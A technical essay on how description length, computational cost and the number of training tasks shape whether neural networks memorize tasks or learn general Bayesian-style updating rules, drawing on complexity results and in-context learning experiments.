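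For almost every such collection, no generator does much better. *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* shows that the counting argument for strings extends to any finite set, so almost every member takes about as many bits to describe as an index into the set.

 

Here the set contains every possible collection of 59,049 concepts, and an index into it takes about 59.6 million bits. The list is only 1.4% longer, and the extra bits encode the order of the concepts, which doesn't affect the predictions.

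As with the 1,000 arbitrary coin biases, the shortest program is practically the list itself, and each additional concept adds about 1,010 bits. E grows as fast as M, so adding hypotheses never leads to a break-even point.

A smaller space can even take longer to describe than a larger one. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 59,049 conjunctions and keeps those that come up heads. About half remain, but nearly all such selections take about 59,000 bits to record, almost 200 times the length of the generator for the full set.

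The space of all 2^1,024 concepts over ten attributes is at the other extreme. Its generator is at least as simple as the one for conjunctions, but with equal priors it is useless for prediction. Whatever labels a learner has seen, exactly half of the concepts consistent with them include any given new input, so the predicted probability stays at one half. A short generator makes the program short, but learning also requires a hypothesis space in which the labels already seen are evidence about new ones.

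The counting argument shows that most collections are incompressible, but it doesn't identify which ones. For example, if the biases of 1,000 coins were successive blocks of digits of pi, they would look arbitrary, but a short program could produce them all.

### Exceptions and uneven priors

Many hypothesis spaces only partly follow a rule. Suppose a space contains the 59,049 conjunctions plus 500 arbitrary concepts. A generator with a list of exceptions takes about 300 + 500 × 1,024 = 512,300 bits, while a full list takes about 1,448,000. Both include the 500 exceptions, so the break-even point depends only on the hypotheses that follow the rule, and the generator is still shorter once there are about 19 conjunctions.

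However, the exceptions now make up nearly all of the program, and each new one makes it longer. This matters most if the irregular share of the hypothesis space stays fixed as the space grows. With 28 attributes, recording which conjunctions are left out would take about 2.6 × 10^11 bits if an arbitrary one in a thousand were excluded, some 3,000 times the size of the pairing transformer's weights. A network the size of that transformer could learn the rule but would have to get most of the exceptions wrong.

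The prior needs a short description too. If each of the 59,049 conjunctions had an arbitrary 16-bit prior, the priors alone would take about 945,000 bits. Listing the conjunctions takes about as many, so generating them by rule instead would only halve the total. An uneven prior can still have a short description if a simple rule produces it. In the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, each attribute had a 30% chance of being required, with true and false equally likely as the required value. This rule takes little more than the number 30% to write down, and with ten attributes it gives 65% of the probability to the 1,161 conjunctions with at most three requirements, which are 2% of the space.

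A heavily concentrated prior can make a list the better choice. Suppose eight conjunctions with no pattern among them carry 99% of the probability, and the other 59,041 share the remaining 1%. A program could list the eight, which takes 127 bits, and guess at random when none of them fits. Adding the generator takes another 300 bits and helps only in the 1% of sequences that come from outside the eight. For one of those sequences, with 100 labeled examples, encoding the labels takes about 100 bits by guessing and about 16 with the generator. The average saving is about 0.84 bits per sequence, so the generator shortens the total description only after roughly 360 sequences. If the rare conjunctions had only 0.01% of the probability, this would take about 36,000 sequences.

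This calculation counts the program's length once, but the savings grow with the amount of data. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a learning algorithm fitted to a single dataset could memorize it, so they train on many tasks.

More data favors the generator only if training keeps producing hypotheses that the list lacks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study the opposite case, in which the training tasks are a fixed set drawn at random from a simple distribution. They compare a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only those tasks, with a generalizing predictor, whose prior is the distribution itself. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so the difference in complexity depends on the number of tasks. The generalizing predictor is a shorter program, but it computes a different function and fits the training data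 a little worse than the memorizing predictor, which is exactly right for those data.

Suppose 1,000 conjunctions are drawn at random from the space with 28 attributes. Listing them takes about 44,000 bits. A program with the generator starts each sequence with all 2.3 × 10^13 conjunctions still possible, so it can use up to 44 bits on the labels before it has identified the right one. A program with the list uses about 10. The list therefore saves up to 34 bits per sequence and makes up for its length after about 1,300 sequences, little more than one for each listed conjunction. With shorter sequences, the list saves less on each one, so it takes more of them to make up for its length.

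If instead every sequence comes from a new conjunction, storing it takes 44 bits and saves at most 34, so the list never shortens the total description. The generator's advantage in total description length therefore depends on how often hypotheses recur as well as on how many there are.

### Parts reused by rule

In this argument, a hypothesis space is compositional if one fixed rule builds all its hypotheses from a limited stock of reusable parts. The generator then consists of the parts and the rule. If the parts are 100 attributes that each take 1,000 bits to define, the stock takes 100,000 bits, and the rule for conjunctions builds 5.2 × 10^47 hypotheses from it. One more attribute adds 1,000 bits and triples the number of hypotheses. The generator's length therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas the length of a list of them grows with the number itself.

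This use of the word is close to the definition in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024), which applies to representations, the patterns of activity inside a brain or a neural network. The paper calls a representation compositional if it takes many bits to describe but a simple function can produce it from sequences of symbols. An arbitrary function needs a lookup table with one entry for every possible sequence, which is 59,049 entries for sequences of ten symbols drawn from a set of three. If each symbol contributes independently, the table needs only three entries, plus a rule for combining the contributions.

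The definition also allows for degrees of compositionality. The meaning of "kicked the bucket" does not follow from its words, so a language full of such idioms would need a long table. In synthetic tests, Elmoznino and colleagues assigned meanings to chunks of several symbols instead of single symbols. The table grew exponentially with chunk size, and measured compositionality fell.

*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) calculates how rare such reuse is among all possible mappings. Three attributes with three values each give 27 objects, which a code can assign to 27 strings of symbols in about 10^28 ways. Only 1,296 of these codes are compositional, meaning that each position in the string always stands for the same attribute and each symbol in that position for the same value. Specifying one of the 1,296 takes about 10 bits,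 compared with about 93 for an arbitrary code. The paper also considers codes in which only some positions follow shared rules, and places their complexity between the two.

Having many parts is not enough if none of them are reused. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) compare a compositional object to a program with a library of functions. On their account, a large library whose functions each serve one separate stretch of code amounts to several unrelated programs. In their experiments on strings, the compression algorithm added a rule only when the estimated saving in length exceeded the length of the rule's own description, which is the break-even condition applied to one rule at a time. They then evolved strings of 128 symbols to score highly on their measure of compositional structure. The grammars of these strings had more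 nested levels, but fewer and shorter rules, than those of strings evolved only to need a complex grammar.

The description-length argument needs only a short rule for generating the hypotheses, and that rule need not combine parts. For example, a one-line rule can generate evenly spaced coin biases. Compositional spaces matter because adding a few parts multiplies the number of hypotheses, so the space quickly becomes too large to list.

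A short generator also does not guarantee that training will find it. A parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of chosen attributes are true, and a short rule generates all such functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on parities of two attributes out of ten, a space of only 45 hypotheses. After 139 labeled examples, the networks were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, although they had learned a space of 2.3 × 10^13 conjunctions well. Across their tasks, the number of functions in a class did not predict how well transformers learned it. The average correlation between the functions was a better predictor, and any two different parity functions are uncorrelated because they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

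## Short programs, running time and network size

Description length is the number of bits in a program, regardless of how long it runs. The generator for conjunctions over 100 attributes fits in about 300 bits, but a program that tested every conjunction it generated could not finish in practice. A network has a limited number of steps for each answer, so it may be unable to use the shortest program.

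### Testing every conjunction

The simplest updating rule tests every conjunction against each example, then counts those that fit all the examples and label the new input "yes". A few lines of code do this for any number of attributes, but each extra attribute triples the running time. A computer that tests a billion conjunctions per second needs 59 microseconds per example with ten attributes, about six hours with 28, and 1.6 × 10^31 years with 100.

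The proof that the posterior map has the same complexity as the prior and likelihood ratios builds the map by dividing by a sum over all the hypotheses. The complexity includes the instructions for that sum but not the steps needed to compute it. If running time is limited, the posterior map may need a much longer program than the prior and the ratios do.

The structure of the hypotheses sometimes allows a shortcut. Veness and Hutter (2014), in *Online Learning of k-CNF Boolean Functions*, studied conjunctions that can require an attribute to be true or ignore it, which gives 2^d hypotheses for d attributes. They show that if every example has the label "yes", the posterior splits into a separate calculation for each attribute. The correct conjunction cannot require an attribute that was false in any example. With equal priors, it requires each of the other attributes with probability one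 half, independently of the rest. The probability that a new input gets a "yes" therefore halves for each of these other attributes that is false in the input. If there are six of them and two are false in the new input, the probability is one quarter.

With 28 attributes, this program stores 28 bits and does not process the 268 million hypotheses individually. The same shortcut works when conjunctions can also require an attribute to be false, because after the first "yes" example there is only one value a conjunction could require for each attribute.

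### Why "no" examples are harder

A "no" example shows that the input breaks at least one requirement, but not which one. In the earlier example with ten attributes, two "yes" examples left 64 conjunctions over six shared attributes. A "no" example that differed from the shared values on P and Q removed the 16 conjunctions that ignore both. A second "no" example that differed on Q and a third attribute, R, would also rule out 16 conjunctions, but 8 of these also ignore P and were already gone, so 40 would remain. Because of this overlap, a program can no longer treat the attributes separately.

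In general, each "no" example gives a set of attributes, and a surviving conjunction must require at least one attribute from every set, so its attributes form a hitting set. A program can count hitting sets by adding and subtracting the overlaps, as above, but n "no" examples have 2^n combinations of overlaps.

Veness and Hutter prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists, and #P covers the corresponding problems of counting solutions. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in #P. Their proof draws the attributes as points on a graph and each "no" example as a line between the two attributes that are false in it. A conjunction survives if it includes at least one end of every line, so no line joins two of the attributes it leaves out. Counting the surviving conjunctions is therefore the same as counting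 the sets of points with no line between them, which is known to be #P-hard. Exact prediction is just as hard, because multiplying the predicted probabilities of successive "no" labels gives the fraction of conjunctions that survive. Unless P = NP, no program can make exact predictions in time polynomial in the number of attributes.

Approximate counting is also hard in general. Liu and Lu (2013), in *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF*, study the same counting problem in terms of logical formulas. For conjunctions, their result means that a fast program can approximate the count to any chosen accuracy if each attribute appears in at most five of the sets. If an attribute can appear in six, no such program exists unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

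These theorems concern the worst case, and a typical dataset may be much easier. After one "yes" example over 28 attributes, a random input satisfies a random surviving conjunction with probability (3/4)^28, or about 1 in 3,000. A "no" label on that input therefore removes very few conjunctions, and a program could estimate the posterior well by sampling the survivors. The difficult datasets contain many near misses, inputs that break only one or two possible requirements. The accuracy that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured on conjunctions over 28 attributes is compatible with the theorems, because a network can do well on most datasets without an exact method for all of them.

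### Inference in Bayesian networks

The same difficulty arises in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. A network of 100 yes/no variables, each with at most three arrows pointing to it, needs at most 800 numbers, but its variables have about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations of values.

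Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a Bayesian network can encode any satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A program that could do inference quickly in every network could therefore solve all such problems quickly. *The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models* notes that Dan Roth showed how to turn counting a formula's solutions into inference in a network. The conjunction example is a counting problem of this kind.

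Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the hardness result to approximations. Huggins reports that they proved it for answers within a fixed margin of the true probability and for answers within a fixed percentage of it. No fast randomized algorithm can guarantee such answers either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

Dagum and Luby also found a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time on a large class of networks, those in which no variable's probability changes too much with the values of the variables that point to it. For example, a cause that raises the probability of its effect from 0.02 to 0.06 changes it by a factor of only 3. If the cause raises the probability from 0 to 1, the factor is infinite, which makes it possible to build logical formulas into the network. The conjunction example falls outside the easier class because the attributes determine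 the label with certainty.

### Updating with and without search

Some updating rules search for the best candidate, such as the most probable hypothesis, but others do not. A closed-form rule evaluates a formula, as in the coin example, where the number of heads is enough. Message passing divides the calculation into local pieces and sends partial results between neighboring variables. Judea Pearl's algorithm does this for Bayesian networks without loops. Suermondt and Cooper's *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* extends it to networks with loops by fixing a few variables to break the loops. The algorithm runs once for each combination of their values, so ten fixed yes/no variables require 1,024 runs. Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo estimate the posterior from random draws. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic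 inference on Bayesian belief networks* describes a sampler whose maximum running time can be calculated from the network before it runs. Formulas and message passing compare no candidates. A sampler may compare them, but it is designed to visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

Inference can be fast even over a large hypothesis space. Veness and Hutter cite Context Tree Weighting, which averages exactly over a very large space of tree-shaped predictors. They attribute its speed, and that of similar methods, to careful design of the prior, which lets a program reuse partial sums instead of visiting every hypothesis. Two hypothesis spaces with equally short generators can therefore differ greatly in how long exact updating takes.

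### Three ways to count the cost of a loop

Time-bounded description length is the length of the shortest program that gives the right answer within a set number of steps. A time limit can change which program is shortest. For five labeled examples over ten attributes, the 300-bit generator with one-by-one testing makes about 295,000 checks, so a limit of 1,000 steps would rule it out. The same limit would allow a table with an entry for each of the 2^55 possible input sequences, which needs about 55 steps to look up an answer if the computer has enough memory.

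A measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin also penalizes running time but does not have this effect. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Testing all the conjunctions over 100 attributes would add only about 160 bits, so a program that could never finish in practice still scores better than a list.

Circuit size is the number of gates in a Boolean circuit, a loop-free diagram of simple operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Each gate works once per input, so a circuit has to include every operation a program would carry out. A large lookup table also takes many gates, so circuit size penalizes both the table and the exhaustive count. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates, which limits how fast the circuit can run if independent gates work at the same time.

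Parameter count is the number of separately adjustable weights in a neural network. It does not measure running time, because a network can use the same weight many times. It also differs from description length, since a network with many weights may have a short description if the weights follow a pattern.

Program length, running time and network size diverge even for one simple loop. Suppose an algorithm repeats a step 100 times, using the same 1,000 16-bit weights once per repetition.

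| Form | Adjustable weights | Multiplications | Bits to describe the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reuses one set of weights | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 16,000 |
| Network with 100 identical layers | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 16,000 |
| Network with 100 layers that all differ | 100,000 | 100,000 | up to 1,600,000 |

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it needs a separate layer for each repetition of a loop. A description of 100 identical layers can be short, because it only has to specify one layer and an instruction to copy it. But unless the network's design ties the layers together, gradient descent has to shape each one separately, so the short description doesn't make the loop correspondingly easy to find.

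A transformer can avoid part of this overhead because it applies the same weights at every position in a sequence and can combine information from many positions at once. For example, it can add up the evidence from 100 coin flips in parallel, so it doesn't need 100 layers. This doesn't work if each step depends on the result of the previous one.

A network can also write out intermediate steps. A language model runs all its layers again for each new piece of text, and each run can read what the earlier runs wrote. By writing 1,000 pieces of intermediate text, it can apply the same weights 1,000 times in sequence. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that powerful search is unlikely to form within one run, but that it could form across several through text output, scratchpads or external memory.

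### The conjecture about learned optimizers

The compression argument implies that a penalty on description length favors learned optimizers. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues add that a penalty on running time should disfavor them, because it rewards doing the optimization during training and storing the results in the weights. They therefore offer the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

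The conjecture is easier to believe for one fixed task than for a task that requires learning from the input. A circuit for a single maze only has to output the route, so any gates that search for it are wasted. But suppose each input contains a set of labeled pictures and a new picture to classify, with different categories each time. The right classifier depends on the labeled pictures, so no one can work it out beforehand. The smallest circuit might therefore have to fit a classifier at run time, which can be a form of optimization.

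Skeptics reply that a circuit with a good rule of thumb for each kind of task might still be faster. This works if there are few kinds of task, but each rule adds gates, so the circuit grows with the number of kinds, much like a list of hypotheses. For a large enough variety of tasks, one general method may take fewer gates than all the separate rules. The conjecture remains open, partly because it depends on a definition of "optimizer" precise enough to apply to circuits.

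Inference is a learning task of this kind, although its general method need not be an optimizer. For conjunctions with only "yes" examples, a small circuit can check each attribute separately and combine the results without searching. When there are "no" examples too, probably no network of moderate size can compute the exact posterior for every dataset over many attributes, even by searching, because most complexity theorists doubt that #P-complete problems have small circuits.

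Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that real training methods penalize length as strongly as the argument needs. They think a hypothetical method that searched for the shortest source code would be more likely to produce an optimizer, but that the case for realistic methods is less clear. Evolution may apply stronger pressure to compress than deep learning does, because it selects DNA, which produces the brain's detailed structure indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts individual weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the route through DNA an "information funnel" and suggest that it favors compressed solutions. They also think most of the optimization for many models of the time would happen in training, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it.

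### Whether inner search wastes computation

The forum post mentioned earlier objects that program length ignores computation, and argues from this that gradient descent rarely selects for search. Human programmers often prefer short code because their time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest code for a problem is often a simple search. One very short sorting program shuffles the items at random until they are in order. Sorting 20 items this way takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average.

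Deep learning, by contrast, adjusts the numbers in a fixed parallel computation, which the post estimates at roughly 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. A network gains little by being shorter than this budget allows, and any computation it spends comparing candidates can't be used to improve a direct answer. The post therefore predicts that trained networks will rely on many overlapping rules of thumb.

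People replying to the post object that its notion of search is too narrow. A program can search without trying every option, for example by breaking a problem into smaller ones or by following rules of thumb about which options are promising. A network might therefore learn many rules of thumb and combine them with a little search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this combination in game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, where trained networks suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position is. The networks make the search much more efficient, but the developers wrote the search procedure, so these systems do not show that training alone would produce one.

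Another reply is that training can favor short programs without an explicit penalty on length. If more settings of the weights produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, training that starts from random weights is more likely to reach a simple one. Whether more settings do produce simple behaviors depends on how the weights determine the behavior. If the model is a single matrix of numbers, almost every setting gives a behavior with no description shorter than the matrix. Critics add that gradient descent may favor functions that are simple in some other sense, such as varying smoothly or being computable with small weights.

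The efficiency objection is much weaker for Bayesian updating than for search. Going through the hypotheses one by one is short but wasteful, and a network with a fixed budget has good reason to avoid it when there are many hypotheses. But counting heads, or handling each attribute separately, is both short and fast. If the posterior has a shortcut like this, preferring fast programs and preferring short ones can lead to the same rule.

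### The shortest map within a given error

Training doesn't require a network to compute the exact posterior, and a network that can't do so can still approximate it. The relevant length may therefore be that of the shortest program whose average error stays below a set tolerance. A natural measure of error is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels using the program's predictions instead of the exact ones. Raising the tolerance never makes the shortest program longer. Average error depends on how often each dataset occurs, so the shortest acceptable program for one collection of datasets may do poorly on another.

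For example, Veness and Hutter describe a fast predictor for conjunctions that learns only from "yes" examples. Suppose it has seen one "yes" example over 28 attributes, and the next input differs from it on 14 of them. The predictor gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 16,384, so it loses less than 0.0001 bits if the label is "no". If the input differs on only one attribute, the predictor gives "yes" a probability of one half and loses one bit if the label is "no". If that input appears 100 times, always with the label "no", the predictor loses 100 bits. The exact rule loses one bit the first time and nothing afterwards, because the first "no" shows that the conjunction requires that attribute.

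The fast predictor can be combined with a memory for "no" examples. For data that a conjunction generated, the exact predictor loses at most d bits in total, where d is the number of attributes, but its running time is exponential. A predictor that only memorizes examples can lose up to 2^d bits. With 28 attributes, these limits are 28 bits and about 268 million bits. The combined method can lose more than the exact predictor, but it runs in polynomial time and its total loss grows no faster than d^2.

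As with the prior concentrated on eight conjunctions, rare cases may not be worth the bits needed to handle them. Suppose 1% of datasets need a special routine that takes 5,000 bits, and a program without it loses half a bit on each of those datasets. Its average loss is 0.005 bits, so with a tolerance of 0.01 bits the shortest acceptable program leaves the routine out. If these datasets made up 5% of the total, the average loss would be 0.025 bits and the program would need the routine or some other improvement, even though the updating problem would be the same.

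Cognitive scientists have proposed something similar for people. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) start from the apparent contradiction that people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies and too little weight to the data in others. They argue that the brain has a recognition model as well as a general-purpose method for approximating Bayes' rule. The recognition model turns a question directly into a probability distribution, and it is tuned so that this distribution is, on average, as close as possible to the true posterior. Because the brain's resources are limited, the model becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones.

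A medical test shows how this could lead people to neglect the prior. Suppose a test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not a patient has the disease. If half the patients have it, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease, so repeating the test's accuracy gives the right answer. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 8%, but the shortcut still gives 90%. The shortcut has a small average error for someone who nearly always sees the first kind of case. If the evidence is usually weak and the prior varies a lot, a limited learner might instead learn to rely too heavily on the prior.

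Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory by changing which questions people were asked, and report that this systematically controlled both kinds of error. The experiment supports the argument about networks only by analogy, because it involved people and the theory limits the resources of the recognition model, not the length of a program. But the analogy identifies a way the description-length argument could fail even when the hypothesis space has a short generator. A network could learn rules of thumb that work for common datasets and are shorter than a general updating rule, or take less computation. A test on data like its training data would give rare datasets too little weight to reveal the difference.

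## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Researchers can test the description-length argument by training the same kind of network on different numbers of tasks, such as ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand, and then giving it examples of a new task. A network that has learned the rule behind the training tasks does about as well on the new task as on the old ones, while one that has only stored the training tasks fails no matter how many examples it gets. If training favors short programs, networks should switch from storing tasks to learning the rule once the number of tasks passes some threshold.

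### Scrambled images of digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They made each task by multiplying the images by one random matrix per task, which scrambles the pixels, and then shuffling the ten labels. A scrambled 7 might have the label 3 in one task and 8 in another. The transformer read a sequence of images from one task and had to predict each label before seeing it. In a new task, it could do this only by learning from the earlier examples in the sequence.

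A plain classifier trained for comparison saw a single image without any examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as it would if each weight stored a fixed amount of information. Once the transformer was large enough and trained on at least 2^13 = 8,192 tasks, it could fit a seemingly unlimited number of them, and it also did well on scramblings it had never seen.

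Kirsch and colleagues then measured how much the transformer's accuracy rose between the first and last predictions in a sequence, and found three phases. With few training tasks, accuracy did not rise, because the network had memorized the tasks and could answer from the first image. With more tasks, accuracy rose, but only on tasks from training, so the network was using the examples to identify which known task it faced. With the most tasks, accuracy also rose on new tasks, even when those tasks used images of clothing instead of digits.

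These phases only partly match the three encodings of the posterior map. The phase in which the network uses examples to identify a known task matches a hypothesis list with an updating rule. Learning an unseen task from examples requires something like a generator, although the results on clothing suggest that the network had learned something broader than a rule for scrambling digits. In the phase with no improvement, the network had probably stored the tasks themselves, as in a hypothesis list, and recognized each one from a single scrambled image, so the examples added no information about the task. This phase does not match an answer table, which would need an entry for every possible sequence of images.

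After 99 examples, the transformer trained on digits classified new scramblings of digits with 73.7% accuracy and scrambled images of clothing with 62.2%. Gradient descent on the same examples reached 70.3% and 50.8%. On CIFAR-10, which contains color photographs of ten kinds of object, the transformer reached only 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The results show that the network learned a useful general procedure, but they don't show how close it came to Bayesian inference, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for these tasks.

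More tasks did not always help. In one run, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau was longer when there were more tasks and shorter when each step used more of them. Within 50,000 training steps, the network generalized only if it had enough tasks but not too many. The upper limit comes from how long gradient descent takes to find the general program, and it does not follow from the description-length argument.

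Kirsch and colleagues also compared several types of network. Performance depended mainly on how much information a network could carry forward about the sequence so far, and much less on its number of weights. A short program may need a large working memory, and description length doesn't measure memory or running time.

### Linear regression with a limited pool of tasks

Many later experiments use linear regression, for which a formula gives the exact Bayesian answer. The standard design comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a regression vector w of eight random numbers from a normal distribution. An example has an input x, also eight random numbers, and a target y, which is the dot product of w and x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. A sequence contains 16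 examples that share the same w, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it.

Before training, the researchers drew a pool of M regression vectors and used only these to generate the training sequences. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network never saw the same sequence twice. After training, they tested it on tasks from the pool and on new tasks from the normal distribution.

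Two Bayesian predictors serve as reference points. Both estimate w and then use the estimate to predict the next target. The memorizing predictor, whose prior gives equal probability to the M tasks in the pool, averages the tasks according to how well they fit the examples so far:

w_mem = p1 × w1 + … + pM × wM, where pi is proportional to exp(−Si / 2σ²)

Here Si is the sum of the squared errors that task i makes on the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights p1 to pM add up to one. The generalizing predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior, and its estimate is

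w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X is a matrix with one example's input in each row, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly toward zero.

A one-dimensional example, where each task is the slope of a line, shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains the slopes 1 and −1, but the examples come from a new task with a slope of 0.3. With inputs of 1 and 2 and no noise in these examples, the targets are 0.3 and 0.6. The squared errors add up to 2.45 for slope 1 and 8.45 for slope −1, which makes slope 1 about 160,000 times as probable. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates a slope of 1.00, while the generalizing predictor computes 1.5 / (5 + 0.25) = 0.29. More examples would bring the generalizing predictor closer to 0.3 and increase the probability that the memorizing predictor assigns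 to slope 1.

Neither predictor is an answer table. A table would be impractical because the input for the last prediction contains 143 numbers, so there would be 2^143 possible inputs even if each number could take only two values. The experiment therefore tests whether a network learns a list of tasks or a generator of tasks. It can't show whether training favors an updating rule over a table.

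### The threshold and the size of the network

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, it performed almost exactly like the memorizing predictor, doing well on tasks in the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, its performance moved gradually toward that of ridge regression.

The change was too gradual to show a clear threshold, but the effect of adding more sequences per task did show one. For pools of up to about 2^14 tasks, extra data moved the network toward the memorizing predictor, as one might expect, since that predictor has the lowest possible training loss. With 2^15 tasks or more, extra data moved the network toward ridge regression, even though other solutions had a lower training loss. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. A smaller, four-layer transformer had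 a threshold of about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks, which did not change with eight times as much data.

A network might generalize because it stores the tasks imprecisely, so that nearby tasks blur together. To test this, the researchers replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

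They also varied the network and its training. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, lowered the threshold, but the networks with lower thresholds also performed worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, while making the larger one wider had no effect. The weight decay result fits the idea that pressure toward simplicity favors the generalizing solution. The effect of size on the small transformer suggests that limited room for the list also matters, at least in small networks.

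The list was nevertheless much smaller than the networks. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so the eight-layer transformer, whose width is 128, has roughly 1.6 million. At 2^14 tasks with 8 numbers each, the list contains 131,072 numbers. The same comparison holds for the small transformer and for a twelve-layer one that Raventós and colleagues used to study regression in more dimensions.

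| Network | Weights | Dimensions | Threshold, in tasks | Numbers in the list | Weights per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 0.2 million | 8 | about 2^11.5 | 23,000 | 8 |
| Eight layers | 1.6 million | 8 | 2^14 to 2^15 | 131,000 to 262,000 | 6 to 12 |
| Twelve layers | 9.4 million | 8 | about 2^14 | 131,000 | 72 |
| Twelve layers | 9.4 million | 16 | about 2^15 | 524,000 | 18 |
| Twelve layers | 9.4 million | 32 | about 2^16 | 2.1 million | 4.5 |

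In eight dimensions, the twelve-layer network has six times as many weights as the eight-layer one but almost the same threshold. If storage set the threshold, the larger network should have kept its list up to a much larger number of tasks. But a network also has to compare every stored task with the examples. If its feedforward blocks have the usual proportions, the eight-layer transformer has about 4,000 hidden units in them, too few to give each of 16,384 tasks its own unit. It might run out of hidden units for the comparison before it ran out of weights to store the tasks.

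### Where a pure length-minimizer would switch

Storing a task at 16 bits per number takes 128 bits. Suppose the generalizing program is 4,000 bits longer than the memorizing one, not counting the memorizing program's list of tasks. By the break-even condition, a process that selected only for program length would switch to the generalizing program at 4,000/128, or about 32 tasks. The transformer's threshold is 500 to 1,000 times higher.

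The 4,000 bits are an assumption, and ridge regression could take up far more space in a transformer than in ordinary code. If length alone put the break-even point at the observed threshold, the generalizing program would have to be 2 to 4 million bits longer than the memorizing one. That is 4% to 8% of the eight-layer transformer's weights at 32 bits each, which is large for a one-line formula but not impossible for a network that has to build matrix inversion from attention and feedforward blocks. Nobody has measured this length, so the threshold alone can't confirm or refute a preference for short programs.

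Counting the data as well as the program moves the break-even point far in the other direction. With 2^14 tasks, the memorizing predictor needs at most 14 more bits to encode a sequence's targets than a predictor that already knows the task. The generalizing predictor needs about 22 extra bits, because it has to find the task among all possible vectors. Memorizing therefore saves at least 8 bits per sequence. The transformer saw about 7,800 sequences for each task, so storing a task takes 128 bits and saves more than 60,000. In a two-part code that counted every training sequence, memorizing would give the shorter total length until the pool contained more than a million tasks.

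The observed threshold lies between these extremes, which could mean that training weighs program length much more heavily than an ordinary two-part code does. Wurgaft and colleagues have tried to estimate this weighting from trained networks.

The results for different dimensions also suggest that fit matters. Doubling the number of dimensions doubles the length of each entry in the list but hardly changes the formula for ridge regression, so a learner that only minimized description length should switch to ridge regression at half as many tasks. But the number of tasks at the switch doubled. This may be because a regression vector with more dimensions takes more examples to estimate, which increases the memorizing predictor's advantage in fit.

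### A race between circuits

Another explanation is that the threshold depends on which solution the network learns first. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied this in a simpler setting. They assigned one of two labels to each of K random items. In each sequence, a one-layer transformer read 100 labeled items, then saw one of them again and had to supply its label. The network could memorize the labels of all K items, or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. Both strategies can answer every training question, so once learned, they fit the training data equally well.

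The threshold was about 10,000 items. With far fewer, the network memorized the labels and failed on new items, and with far more it learned to copy. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights mostly did one or the other.

Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a model in which the attention part learns to copy, the feedforward part learns to memorize, and the network adds their outputs. The time needed to learn copying does not depend on K, the number of items. In their measurements, memorization time grew as K^0.7, so twice as many items took about 1.6 times as long. Because training changes the weights in response to errors, the attention part never learns to copy if the feedforward part memorizes the labels quickly enough to leave few errors. If there are too many items, the attention part learns to copy first.

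The theory predicts that longer sequences raise the threshold, because copying takes longer to learn from them. The predicted threshold is proportional to the sequence length to the power of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the sequence length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Program length does not predict this increase, because the length of a list of labels does not depend on the number of items in each sequence, and a program that searches the sequence for a match is about as short for 200 items as for 100.

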